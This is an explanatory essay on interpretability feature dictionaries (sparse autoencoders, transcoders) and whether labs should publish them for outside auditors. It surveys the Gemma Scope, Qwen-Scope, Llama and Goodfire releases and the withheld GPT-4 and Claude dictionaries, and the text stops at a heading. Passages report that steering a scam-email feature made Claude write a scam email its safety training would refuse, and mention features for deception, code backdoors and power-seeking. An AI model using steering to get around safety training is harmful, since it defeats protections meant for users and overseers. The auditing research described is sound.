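# Should AI labs release trained feature dictionaries so that outside auditors can inspect their models?

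## What a feature dictionary is and what an auditor needs to use one

A feature dictionary is a neural network that researchers train to break a language model's internal activity into parts that people can often name, such as "Korean text" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". The language model is also a neural network, and it predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It does this through billions of multiplications that produce unlabeled numbers, which researchers try to label using dictionaries. Dictionaries come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks work internally. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team have all trained dictionaries on their own models.

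Some of these companies have published dictionaries, mainly for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They have mostly kept private the dictionaries for closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service. Some people want the companies to release those too, so that outsiders can inspect the models for faults. Others would keep them private, let approved auditors use them under supervision, or ask the labs for something else.

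Outside auditors examine a model without working for the company that made it. Academic groups mostly study open-weight models because those are the ones they can look inside. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and non-profit evaluators of AI capabilities, such as METR, also test closed models by agreement with the developer. What auditors can do depends on their access. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, and white-box access means reading or changing what goes on inside the model. A feature dictionary is a white-box tool. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts outside access into three levels: black-box with minimal information, a "grey-box" middle, and white-box with comprehensive information. It describes the lowest level as suitable for minor updates and low-risk models, and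 the middle one as suitable for releases with a large jump in capability.

### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text in layers. For each token it carries a running list of numbers, the residual stream, from the first layer to the last. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe each layer as two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. Each step reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back:

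$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Each step in the model only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of everything the earlier steps added. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token.

Reading an activation one number at a time mostly fails, because a single unit of the network (a neuron) usually doesn't stand for just one thing. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They explain this with a hypothesis called superposition: the network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept with its own combination of neurons, which is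 a direction in the space of activations. These combinations overlap, but the network can still tell them apart because only a few concepts are present at once.

If that is right, the set of directions is what to look for. Bricken and colleagues took a model with a single layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries on it with as many as 131,072 features, each of which is one learned direction. They left open whether the model is composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

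### The sparse autoencoder

The most common kind of dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers into a list $f$ of $M$ feature strengths, where $M$ (the width) is much larger than $n$. The decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

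The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions $d_1, \dots, d_M$, so $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of these directions. The reconstruction error is $x - \hat{x}$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero.

Training minimises a loss with two terms, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write in general form as

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

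The first term penalizes error, the second penalizes the use of many features, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. These aims conflict because, for a given width and training method, a description with fewer features is usually less accurate.

A toy example shows the tradeoff between accuracy and using few features. Suppose each activation is three numbers and the dictionary has four features, with directions (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) and (0.6,0.8,0), leaving out the constants. The first three features reproduce the activation (3, 4, 0.2) exactly, with strengths 3, 4 and 0.2. The fourth feature alone, at strength 5, gives (3, 4, 0), which is off by 0.2 in the last place. The penalty for a description is its squared error plus $\lambda S$, where $S$ is the number of active features and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The exact description has a penalty of 0.3, while the single feature has a penalty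 of 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.14. Adding the third feature at strength 0.2 removes the error but raises the penalty to 0.2, so the best description is the fourth feature alone. If the first direction stood for bridges, the second for San Francisco and the fourth for the Golden Gate Bridge, a person would also want that description. Without the fourth feature, the dictionary would have to describe the Golden Gate Bridge using the separate features for bridges and San Francisco.

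The encoder has to find this answer in one pass, and the choice of $\sigma$ matters a good deal. Suppose that it simply measures how far the activation points along each direction (the dot product). It gets 3, 4, 0.2 and 5. The early choice for $\sigma$ was ReLU, which zeroes negative values and leaves the rest. All four features would survive, and the decoder would add them up to (6, 8, 0.2), about double the right answer. Two newer rules cut harder:

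- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the others. With $k = 1$ only the 5 survives.
- JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold $\theta$, zeroes any value below it and passes larger values through unchanged. With every threshold at 4.5, again only the 5 survives.

With $k = 2$, TopK would also keep the 4 and the sum would be wrong again, which is why training does not leave the encoder as plain dot products. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) starts the encoder as a copy of the decoder, then lets the two diverge during training.

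The older ReLU dictionaries usually take $S$ to be the sum of the strengths, because a plain count gives the training procedure no slope to follow. But penalizing the sum also makes every strength too small. In the toy case, with $\lambda$ at 0.4, the best value for the fourth feature falls from 5 to 4.8. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought TopK to language models partly to avoid this. TopK fixes the number of active features directly, so it needs no penalty and the loss is just the reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues keep a penalty but make it a true count, and estimate the missing slope from values close to the threshold. On the open-weight model Gemma 2 9B, their JumpReLU dictionaries matched or slightly beat TopK in accuracy at the same number of active features.

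### How big a real one is

Qwen's model card for its widest dictionary on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, lists an encoder matrix of 131,072 by 2,048 for each layer, a decoder matrix with those dimensions reversed, and two short lists of constants. That is about 537 million numbers per layer. The model has 48 layers, each with its own dictionary, so the full set comes to nearly 26 billion numbers. This is about 85 per cent of the model's own size, which Qwen gives as 30.5 billion parameters for a later chat version. For any token, though, exactly 100 of a layer's 131,072 features are active.

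Each dictionary fits one layer of one model (Qwen Team, *Qwen-Scope*, 2026). This matters for an audit because labs tend to train dictionaries on a "base" model, while the public usually uses a version that has had further training. The Qwen Team considers it reasonable in most situations to use a base-model dictionary on the later versions. McDougall and colleagues took more care and trained their dictionaries further on chat data for the chat versions of Gemma 3.

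### Transcoders

An SAE shows which features are present at a layer. It does not show how the layer's computation turned earlier features into later ones, because the MLP in between is a tangle of neurons whose effect changes with the input. A transcoder is a close relative that addresses this. It takes what enters the MLP and learns to produce what comes out, again through a wide layer of which only a few features are active. In the version of Dunefsky and colleagues the loss is

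$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $z$ its list of feature strengths.

When transcoders replace the MLPs, the direct effect of an earlier feature $i$ on a later feature $j$ at the same token is the activation of $i$ on the current prompt times the dot product of $i$'s decoder direction with $j$'s encoder direction. The dot product is the same for every prompt, and anyone with the transcoders can compute it. The activation changes with the prompt, and measuring it requires running the model. A link with a large dot product may never matter in practice because feature $i$ hardly ever fires.

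Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea across layers at Anthropic. In a cross-layer transcoder each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The estimate of the output at layer $\ell$ is then a sum over all features up to that point:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

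with $a^{\ell'}$ the feature strengths at layer $\ell'$. This makes the resulting chains of cause much shorter. They drew such chains as "attribution graphs". For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their model completed with "DAG", the graph has paths from the words Digital, Analytics and Group to features that promote the first letter of each, and from there to the output. The graph also contains nodes for reconstruction error, where the transcoder missed something. And it takes as given which earlier tokens the model attended to, so it leaves that part of the computation unexplained. An open-source tool, *circuit-tracer*, now builds these graphs for anyone who has a model and a set of transcoders for it.

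### Where the labels come from

Training produces directions and no names. Feature 6,159 is just a column of numbers until somebody works out what sets it off, and with millions of features that somebody is nearly always another language model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Run the model on a large body of text (they used 10 million tokens) and record where each feature fires.
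2. For each feature, show a language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which it fires, with the relevant tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description to a scoring model, along with a mix of fresh snippets, and ask which ones should set the feature off. A good description lets the scorer sort them correctly.

They put the cost of writing the descriptions at $200 per million features. At that rate, describing the 6.3 million features in the Qwen dictionary would cost about $1,260.

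The labels are cheap to produce, and some describe their features poorly. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an older scoring method gave the description "stop" a high score. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that comes before. The labels on public pages such as Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* may also come from a fairly weak model. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini writes the default labels on Neuronpedia, the main public site for browsing features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a label as a hypothesis to test on new text, including text chosen to disprove it.

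A feature's label also depends on the text run through the model. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features per layer for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15 per cent of features never fired in their 10 million tokens, and 30 per cent fired no more than 200 times. With longer passages, the share that never fired fell to 5 per cent. This should worry an auditor more than a researcher, because if a model has a feature for some rare and harmful behaviour, ordinary web text may never activate it, leaving the auditor no label to search for.

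### Steering

Features also let a researcher change what the model does. In steering, one adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation while the model runs, and lets the later layers carry on from there:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $d$ the direction and $\alpha$ the dose, which is positive to strengthen the feature and negative to suppress it. In the toy case, $\alpha = -5$ on the fourth feature turns (3, 4, 0.2) into (0, 0, 0.2). This edit preserves the 0.2 that the dictionary failed to capture, which Lamsiyah and colleagues point out is an advantage. Someone who swaps in the dictionary's reconstruction instead also deletes that error, and then cannot tell whether the feature edit or the deletion altered the output.

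The best-known demonstration is Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, from 2024. Researchers turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model, and its replies began to centre on the bridge. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues describe the underlying research in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). *Qwen-Scope* reports a case closer to an auditor's work. A Qwen3 model prompted in English switched to Chinese partway through its answer. The team ranked the features by how strongly they activated on the bad response, found one for Chinese text near the top, suppressed it and got an answer in English.

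An auditor can find a feature worth steering by searching the labels or by comparing how strongly features activate on different prompts. For the comparison, the auditor collects prompts that show the behaviour and prompts that do not, runs both sets, and picks the features whose average strength differs most between them. This is probably the better method for an auditor with a particular suspicion because it does not rely on a label that GPT-4o-mini wrote, but it does require running the model.

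### What an auditor can do with each kind of access

Nearly everything described above requires activations from the running model. The encoder's input $x$ is a list of 2,048 numbers in the Qwen case, and an auditor cannot get it from the text of a prompt without running the model. Qwen's sample code loads the 30-billion-parameter model, runs "The capital of France is" through it, captures the residual stream at one layer, and then multiplies by the encoder matrix. Activations from a different model will not work, because the directions are specific to one layer of one model.

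Nobody can apply a feature dictionary to a new prompt without the activations that its model produces on that prompt. If a lab releases a closed model's dictionary instead of its weights and doesn't supply activations, it has published only a list of features.

| Task | (a) Dictionary alone | (b) Dictionary and weights | (c) Dictionary and activations from the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browse features and any labels the lab provides | Yes | Yes | Yes |
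| Compare directions; compute fixed links between transcoder features | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Find which output words a feature promotes | No | Yes | Only if the lab shares the model's output matrix |
| See which features fire on a new prompt | No | Yes | Yes, for prompts the lab agrees to run |
| Write new labels or test old ones | No | Yes | Yes, given activations for enough text |
| Measure the reconstruction error | No | Yes, and its effect on the model's output | Its size only |
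| Trace a chain of cause on a given prompt | No | Yes | In part; routes through attention need weights |
| Steer the model | No | Yes | No, unless the lab runs the altered model |

The dictionary of 16 million features that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained for GPT-4 is a real case close to column (a). They published an online viewer where anyone can browse the features and sample texts, but they released dictionary files only for the much smaller GPT-2. Nobody outside OpenAI can find out which features fire when GPT-4 gets a suspicious request, and they still couldn't if they had the GPT-4 dictionary file.

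Reading features from the model's weights, with no text at all, is a partial exception. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) multiplies each feature's direction by the model's unembedding matrix, the table that converts the final residual stream into a score for every possible next token. For one feature of Gemma 2 9B, the top tokens were variants of freezer, ice, cold and refrigeration. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed the paper's test for pointing at a coherent group of tokens, though the share depends on the cut-off. These links were real, since in 88 to 100 per cent of matched comparisons, removing such a feature moved the score of its top token more than removing a comparison feature did.

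Dunefsky and colleagues do something similar on the input side. They multiply a transcoder feature's encoder direction by the table that turns tokens into their first activations. For one feature in GPT-2, the top tokens were owsky, zyk, chenko and kowski, which are endings of Polish and other European surnames. *Circuit Insights* (2025) also labels transcoder features from weights, but its method does not work on SAEs and does poorly on features that depend on context. All of these methods need at least one matrix from the model, so strictly they belong in column (b). A lab could in principle publish those matrices and hold back the rest. Outsiders could then give some features rough names, but they could not tell when any of them fires.

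The arrangement in column (c) has more than one version. The lab can send raw activations for the auditor to run through the encoder. For one layer of the Qwen model, that is 2,048 numbers per token, which is little data for a few hundred test prompts but about 20 billion numbers if the auditor wants to redo the labels on 10 million tokens. Or the lab can run the encoder itself and send only the 100 active features for each token. That is far less data, but the auditor cannot compute the reconstruction error, and so cannot see how much of the activation the dictionary missed. In either version, an auditor who can submit prompts can follow up a suspicion by comparing feature strengths on prompts that do and do not show the behaviour, while one who receives a fixed batch can study only the situations the lab included.

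## The case for publishing, and what has been published so far

An auditor who has both a model's weights and its dictionary can do everything in the table above without the lab's help. Most people who argue for publishing dictionaries have this situation in mind. The argument comes mainly from those who have published them: interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Alibaba, academics at Fudan University, and the site Neuronpedia. They write mostly about research and only occasionally about audits, so parts of the case below go beyond what they wrote.

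### Why release the files

Training a full set of dictionaries is expensive, and publishing one saves others from repeating the work. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes research outside industry as "limited by the high cost of training a comprehensive suite of SAEs". Training the Gemma Scope suite took more than a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) gives "reducing the need for redundant SAE training" as a reason for its release. Publishing probes (simple classifiers trained on activations to detect one known property) would save much less because, as McDougall and colleagues point out, they are much cheaper to make. A published dictionary also saves work only on the model it was trained for, so one for Gemma 2 is no use on Gemma 3.

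A shared dictionary also lets people check each other's findings. If a team reports that a particular feature pushes a Qwen model into Chinese, anyone with the files can suppress that feature and see whether the output changes. He and colleagues hope public dictionaries will become "a common language for researchers to communicate and share insights". Lieberum and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI had trained dictionaries on proprietary models, which made it harder for others to build on the work.

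Some releases allow stricter checks because auditors can compare results across dictionaries. Gemma Scope has more than 2,000 dictionaries, with several for each location in the model that differ in how many features are active at once. Gemma Scope 2 adds a few that differ only in their random starting values. A feature that appears in only one of these may be an accident of training rather than part of the model.

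A dictionary can also contain more features than a small team could inspect by hand. The main Gemma Scope release has more than 30 million, and one person working full time would need about 250 years to spend a minute on each. Language models write the labels, but people still have to decide which features deserve a closer look, and different people will look for different things. McDougall and colleagues list problems they hope outsiders will take up, and several of these are attempts to discredit the tool, such as finding tasks on which simpler methods do as well. It seems plausible that a large group of searchers would find more than a small one, but none of these teams measured this.

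For an audit, the best reason to publish is probably that it makes auditors independent of the company. Auditors who hold their own copy of the dictionary don't need permission to run a test and don't have to reveal what they are testing for. The company cannot cut them off after an embarrassing result or quietly replace their copy. Both Gemma Scope releases carry the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and use the files, even commercially, as long as they credit the source. Google cannot withdraw the licence from people who keep to its terms. The licence covers only the dictionaries, though. An auditor also needs the model, and Lieberum and colleagues note that the Gemma 2 models come under a different, custom licence.

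None of these teams argues that published dictionaries already catch dangerous faults. McDougall and colleagues list auditing games, experiments in which investigators look for a fault that others have planted in a model, among the open problems. *Qwen-Scope* also lists detecting deception and hidden objectives as future work. One reason to publish dictionaries, then, is to let more people find out whether they work.

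### Releases by the models' own developers

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of feature dictionaries for Gemma 2, in 2024. It covers every layer of the versions with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and three layers of the 27-billion version. Each layer of the two smaller models has separate dictionaries for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Nearly all the dictionaries were trained on the base models. The only ones trained on a chat model cover three layers of the 9-billion version, so an auditor of a chat product had few dictionaries that exactly matched the model.

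Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, fills that gap. It covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and every dictionary for a base model has a counterpart for the chat version. It includes transcoders for every layer, so outsiders can trace cause and effect in all ten models, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest sizes. It also has "crosscoders", which learn a single set of features from four layers at once and so can pick up a concept spread over several of them.

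Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* gives advice that an auditor could use directly. To find features connected to a behavioural trait, it recommends the residual-stream dictionaries with about 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active on a token. To trace chains of cause and effect, it suggests the narrower transcoders, because the computation grows quickly with width. McDougall and colleagues also put online a public demonstration of safety-relevant features in the 27B chat model. By the time of the release, the team had made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still hoped others would find the suite useful.

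Alibaba's Qwen team followed in April 2026 with 14 sets of dictionaries for seven models, three from the Qwen3 series and four from Qwen3.5. The dictionaries cover every layer, but only the residual stream, and the release includes no transcoders. Six sets of the models' weights are base versions, and the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, is tuned to follow instructions. Qwen3.5-27B is therefore the only one whose instruction-tuned version an auditor can inspect without checking how well dictionaries trained on a base version transfer to it.

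The terms of the Qwen release are stranger than Google's. *Qwen-Scope* forbids using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities" or to produce and spread several kinds of harmful content. Violators automatically lose their authorization, and the project's owner has the final say on what the terms mean.

Reading features during an audit looks safe under these terms. Steering is less clearly allowed, since it deliberately interferes with the model, and a paid audit for a corporate customer might not count as scientific research. But Alibaba Cloud advertises the same dictionaries for controlling a model's output and improving its training, so the company evidently doesn't object to all practical interference. It may never enforce the clause against an auditor. Still, an auditor who relies on these dictionaries is less independent than one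 who relies on Gemma Scope, because Alibaba decides what counts as a violation.

### Llama, and Goodfire's filter

Groups outside Meta trained the best-known dictionaries for its Llama models. The Fudan group's Llama Scope has 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, covering four locations in each of 32 layers at two widths. The group also published its tools for training, labelling and viewing dictionaries.

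The other main source is Goodfire, an interpretability company and the only publisher here that removed features because of what they represent. In December 2024, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues announced in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* that customers could use a dictionary for that model through the company's online service. They had deleted about 3.5 per cent of its features, and about 30 per cent of those in an earlier dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B. Both figures include dead features, which never fire and which the company would have had reason to delete anyway. McGrath and colleagues don't report how many of the deleted features were dead, so readers can't tell from these figures how many harmful features either dictionary had, or whether the smaller model had more.

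Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content. McGrath and colleagues traced them to the training text, a large public collection of real conversations with chatbots, some of which were unpleasant. They did not think releasing dictionaries for the leading open models of the time would meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or mass persuasion, because the models did not seem capable enough. They promised to track those risks and develop safety tests as their work scaled up. They also saw research uses for the unfiltered dictionaries and invited safety researchers to request them by email.

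These positions are consistent if the filter was meant to keep ugly material out of a commercial product rather than to prevent a catastrophe. The filter still makes auditing harder. Features about crime are among those an auditor would most want, and deleting one from the dictionary leaves the concept in the model. The auditor would then see an activation that the dictionary reconstructs badly, with no named feature to explain why. The auditor could ask Goodfire for the full version, but would then need someone's permission again, and Goodfire set out no criteria for who counts as a safety researcher.

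In January 2025 Goodfire went further and released the dictionary files for both models (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). Each dictionary covers a single layer, the 19th in the smaller model and the 50th in the larger. Goodfire did not mention the filter in the announcement, so people who download the files cannot tell from it whether the same features are missing. An auditor should probably find out before treating a missing feature as evidence about Llama.

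### What OpenAI and Anthropic showed

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each described a dictionary for a closed model, but neither lab released its dictionary. Both have far more features than the dictionaries in the releases above, which have at most about a million.

OpenAI's 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 covers one layer, five-sixths of the way through the model. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) describes the release of a paper and code with the viewer and the GPT-2 dictionaries. In the paper, Gao and colleagues report that 7 per cent of the 16 million features were dead, and they give a fitted formula that predicts reconstruction error from the number of features and the number active at once. They also report that when they replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained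 with a tenth of the compute.

OpenAI withheld the GPT-4 dictionary itself, the model's activations and the text used for training. It also withheld the ratio between the dictionary's width and the length of GPT-4's activations, which He and colleagues mark as proprietary in a comparison of the main dictionary projects. Releasing the dictionary would reveal this ratio, because one side of the encoder matrix is as long as an activation. OpenAI conceded that many features have no clear pattern and that it lacked good ways to check whether an interpretation is valid. Outsiders could have helped with that if they had been able to run the dictionary.

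Anthropic showed more about what its features do. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Roughly 65 per cent of the features in the largest were dead. All three dictionaries accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. Readers can open a page for an individual feature and see text that activates it, including both the strongest examples and randomly chosen ones. The researchers identified features for deception, for backdoors in code and for developing biological weapons. In one of the steering experiments, they turned up a feature for scam emails, and Claude wrote a scam email that it would ordinarily have refused to write because of its safety training.

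Anthropic did not release the dictionary files. It also left out the model's size and the units on some plots, and it used a simplified tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Templeton and colleagues connect these choices to Claude being proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". When the model declined to explain how to make methamphetamine, one feature contributed more than any other to the word "cannot". They did not link to the texts that activate this feature because those texts are unpleasant to read, but somebody auditing Claude's refusals would want to start with it.

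The example texts, which come from two public datasets, have a bigger gap because they include none of the formatted conversations Anthropic used to tune Claude to behave as an assistant. Templeton and colleagues warn that the examples may therefore poorly illustrate features related to such conversations, and most people use Claude through conversations. A reader can learn from the paper that a scam-email feature exists and that it had an effect in the prompt shown, but not how often it fires in ordinary use.

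| Release | Model | Who trained it | Layers | Width | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | Developer | All in 2B and 9B; three in 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | Third party (Fudan University and others) | All 32 | 32,000 and 128,000 | Open download |
| Goodfire's Llama dictionaries (2025) | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | Third party | One each | Not announced | Open download |
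| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3: 270M to 27B, base and chat | Developer | All | 16,000 and 262,000; up to 1 million at four layers | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Developer | All | 32,000 to 128,000 | Open download; no non-scientific interference with the model |
| GPT-4 dictionary (2024) | GPT-4 | Developer | One, late | Up to 16 million | Files withheld; public viewer |
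| Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries (2024) | Claude 3 Sonnet | Developer | One, middle | 1, 4 and 34 million | Files withheld; public browser |

### Newer models

Neither company appears to have gone further since. In October 2026 Neuronpedia listed about 40 models, all open-weight. The list is incomplete and lacks, for instance, two dictionaries that Goodfire released for a very large DeepSeek model. Still, a downloadable dictionary for a leading closed model would be big news in this small field, so Neuronpedia would probably list it.

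Dictionaries for newer open-weight models continue to appear, often from individuals. Neuronpedia has sets by the researcher David Chanin for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and the smaller version of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Bartosz Cywinski supplied one for the larger Olmo 3, and Andy Arditi a set for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues released dictionaries for the instruction-tuned versions of three small Qwen3 models with their paper *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. Qwen's own release covers two of those sizes, but only as base models. He, Wang and colleagues still describe the supply of open dictionaries as limited.

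The closed labs contribute to this open work, but with models other than their flagships. Anthropic helps fund Neuronpedia, and Anthropic researchers developed several of the site's newest tools, including one that translates a model's internal activity into text. Visitors use these tools on open-weight models. OpenAI worked with Neuronpedia on a release for a small model that writes Python code. Both companies seem willing to share methods, but they don't share their work applying those methods to the models they sell.

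### What outsiders have done with the releases

Much of the outside use goes through Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer. Each feature has a permanent link, and visitors can search more than 50 million features and other directions by the meaning of their labels. They can also run their own text through a model to see which features respond most strongly, or steer the model and read the result. For the models it hosts, the site gives people without specialised hardware a good part of what an auditor gets from having both the dictionary and the weights.

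Several results in the previous section came from outsiders working on Gemma 2, including the counts of features that never fired and the tests of reading features from weights alone. Stanford's AxBench, which used the Gemma Scope dictionaries, found that simple baselines steered models better than sparse autoencoders did. Google DeepMind had published the files, so a group with no stake in them could test them and report a disappointing result, as the argument about checking would predict.

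Labs have also used ideas from outside researchers. After training the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues adjusted a few of them with a method that favours features that affect the model's predictions, not only those that help reproduce its activations. Researchers connected with Apollo Research, a safety organisation, introduced the method, and Adam Karvonen later refined it into the short final step that Google DeepMind used.

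OpenAI's paper also had plenty of influence, but through its training method. The Fudan group built its dictionaries with a modified version of OpenAI's TopK. The Qwen team also used TopK, and added an extra training term from the same paper that keeps features from dying. Other researchers could not build on the GPT-4 features themselves in this way. Publishing the method doesn't help outsiders inspect GPT-4, though an advocate of secrecy could fairly say that it gave people who want to train dictionaries the most useful part.

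In the most interesting case for auditors, outsiders made the dictionary as well. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two dictionaries for DeepSeek R1, one trained on general reasoning and the other on mathematics. R1 is an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Goodfire's researchers tried their usual method of steering the model from the first token of its reasoning, but it did not work. They had to wait until R1 had finished a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Over 95 per cent of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", and the researchers suspect that the model treats this opening as part of the prompt. They also found that steering some features too strongly returned the model to its original behaviour before its output eventually broke down.

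An auditor who didn't know this could suppress a suspicious feature from the first token, see no change, and naturally conclude that the feature has no influence on the behaviour, when the edit may have come too early. Goodfire had not seen either effect in models that don't reason at length, so practice on older models would not have prepared an auditor for them.

Most of this is research on dictionaries or on how models work, and little of it is auditing in the ordinary sense of examining a product for faults. Arditi's "Finding Misaligned Persona Features in Open-Weight Models", which is on Neuronpedia's list, comes closer, judging by its title. It too concerns models that anyone can download.

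### The distance from the frontier

Sceptics can object that these releases cover the wrong models. The largest models for which a developer has published dictionaries have 27 to 35 billion parameters, and the most capable systems are closed. If the faults that matter most appear only in very capable models, auditors might never find them in Gemma. The publishers partly accept this. McDougall and colleagues moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because a more advanced model would let people study more complex and potentially harmful behaviour.

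Outsiders can train and release dictionaries even for very large models, as Goodfire did for R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, another very large open-weight model. Most independent researchers would struggle to run R1, so Goodfire also uploaded databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Researchers who rely on these databases can only browse, much as they can with OpenAI's viewer. But an auditor who can rent enough hardware can run R1 itself, which is impossible with GPT-4 because OpenAI has not released its weights.

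Open-weight models are also worth auditing for their own sake, not just as practice. Even when stronger models exist, businesses and individuals use open-weight ones, and nobody can recall downloaded copies. Dictionaries are now available for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, so auditors of open-weight models are not limited to those from 2024.

The objection holds for closed models. Auditors can apply methods and warnings from open models, such as the warning about steering too early, but not the features themselves. They would need the closed model's own dictionary and its activations.

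Goodfire thought its release added little risk because the Llama models were not capable enough to be dangerous. This argument is weaker for more capable models, but those are also the models for which a public dictionary would be most useful to an auditor.

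## The case for keeping dictionaries inside the lab, and the risks of release

The case for withholding a dictionary is strongest for closed models. A dictionary is expensive to train, and a lab can use it to improve its own products. It also reveals facts about a model whose design the company keeps secret. Outsiders would gain little from a release, because they don't have the model's activations and so couldn't run the dictionary on any prompt. The lab has the activations, so it can inspect the model itself and publish what it finds. A lab that withholds a dictionary can still release it later, but it can't take the dictionary back once people have downloaded it.

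The case for keeping dictionaries inside the lab is weaker for open-weight models, because outsiders can use the dictionary and there is no secret design to protect. The main remaining worry is misuse.

### What the labs have said, and what others suspect

The closest thing to a stated reason for withholding dictionaries is Anthropic's remark that Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary for safety and competitive reasons. Templeton and colleagues were referring to details such as the model's size, not the dictionary files. Applying the remark to the files is an inference, but an easy one, because anyone with the files could work out part of the model's size.

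Anthropic explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally doesn't publish research that makes AI systems more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. It puts mechanistic interpretability in a different category, the study of whether AI systems are really safe. The policy therefore gives no reason to hold back interpretability research, and Anthropic has published a great deal of it. It is less clear which category a trained dictionary belongs in once a lab starts using it to improve a product.

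The Qwen team released its dictionaries under a licence that forbids harmful uses, but concedes in *Qwen-Scope* that interpretability research "does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse".

Outsiders have speculated about other motives. In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team was under a lot of pressure to help the company build more capable models. Another guessed that the team more likely chose its research almost freely.

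A company might also fear that the public would misread its features. Templeton and colleagues warn that a feature for dangerous AI can be active without the model having malicious goals. But they also published a long list of such features, including one for "Expressions of desire to seize power", so Anthropic can't have been very worried about this.

### The 2023 debate about publishing at all

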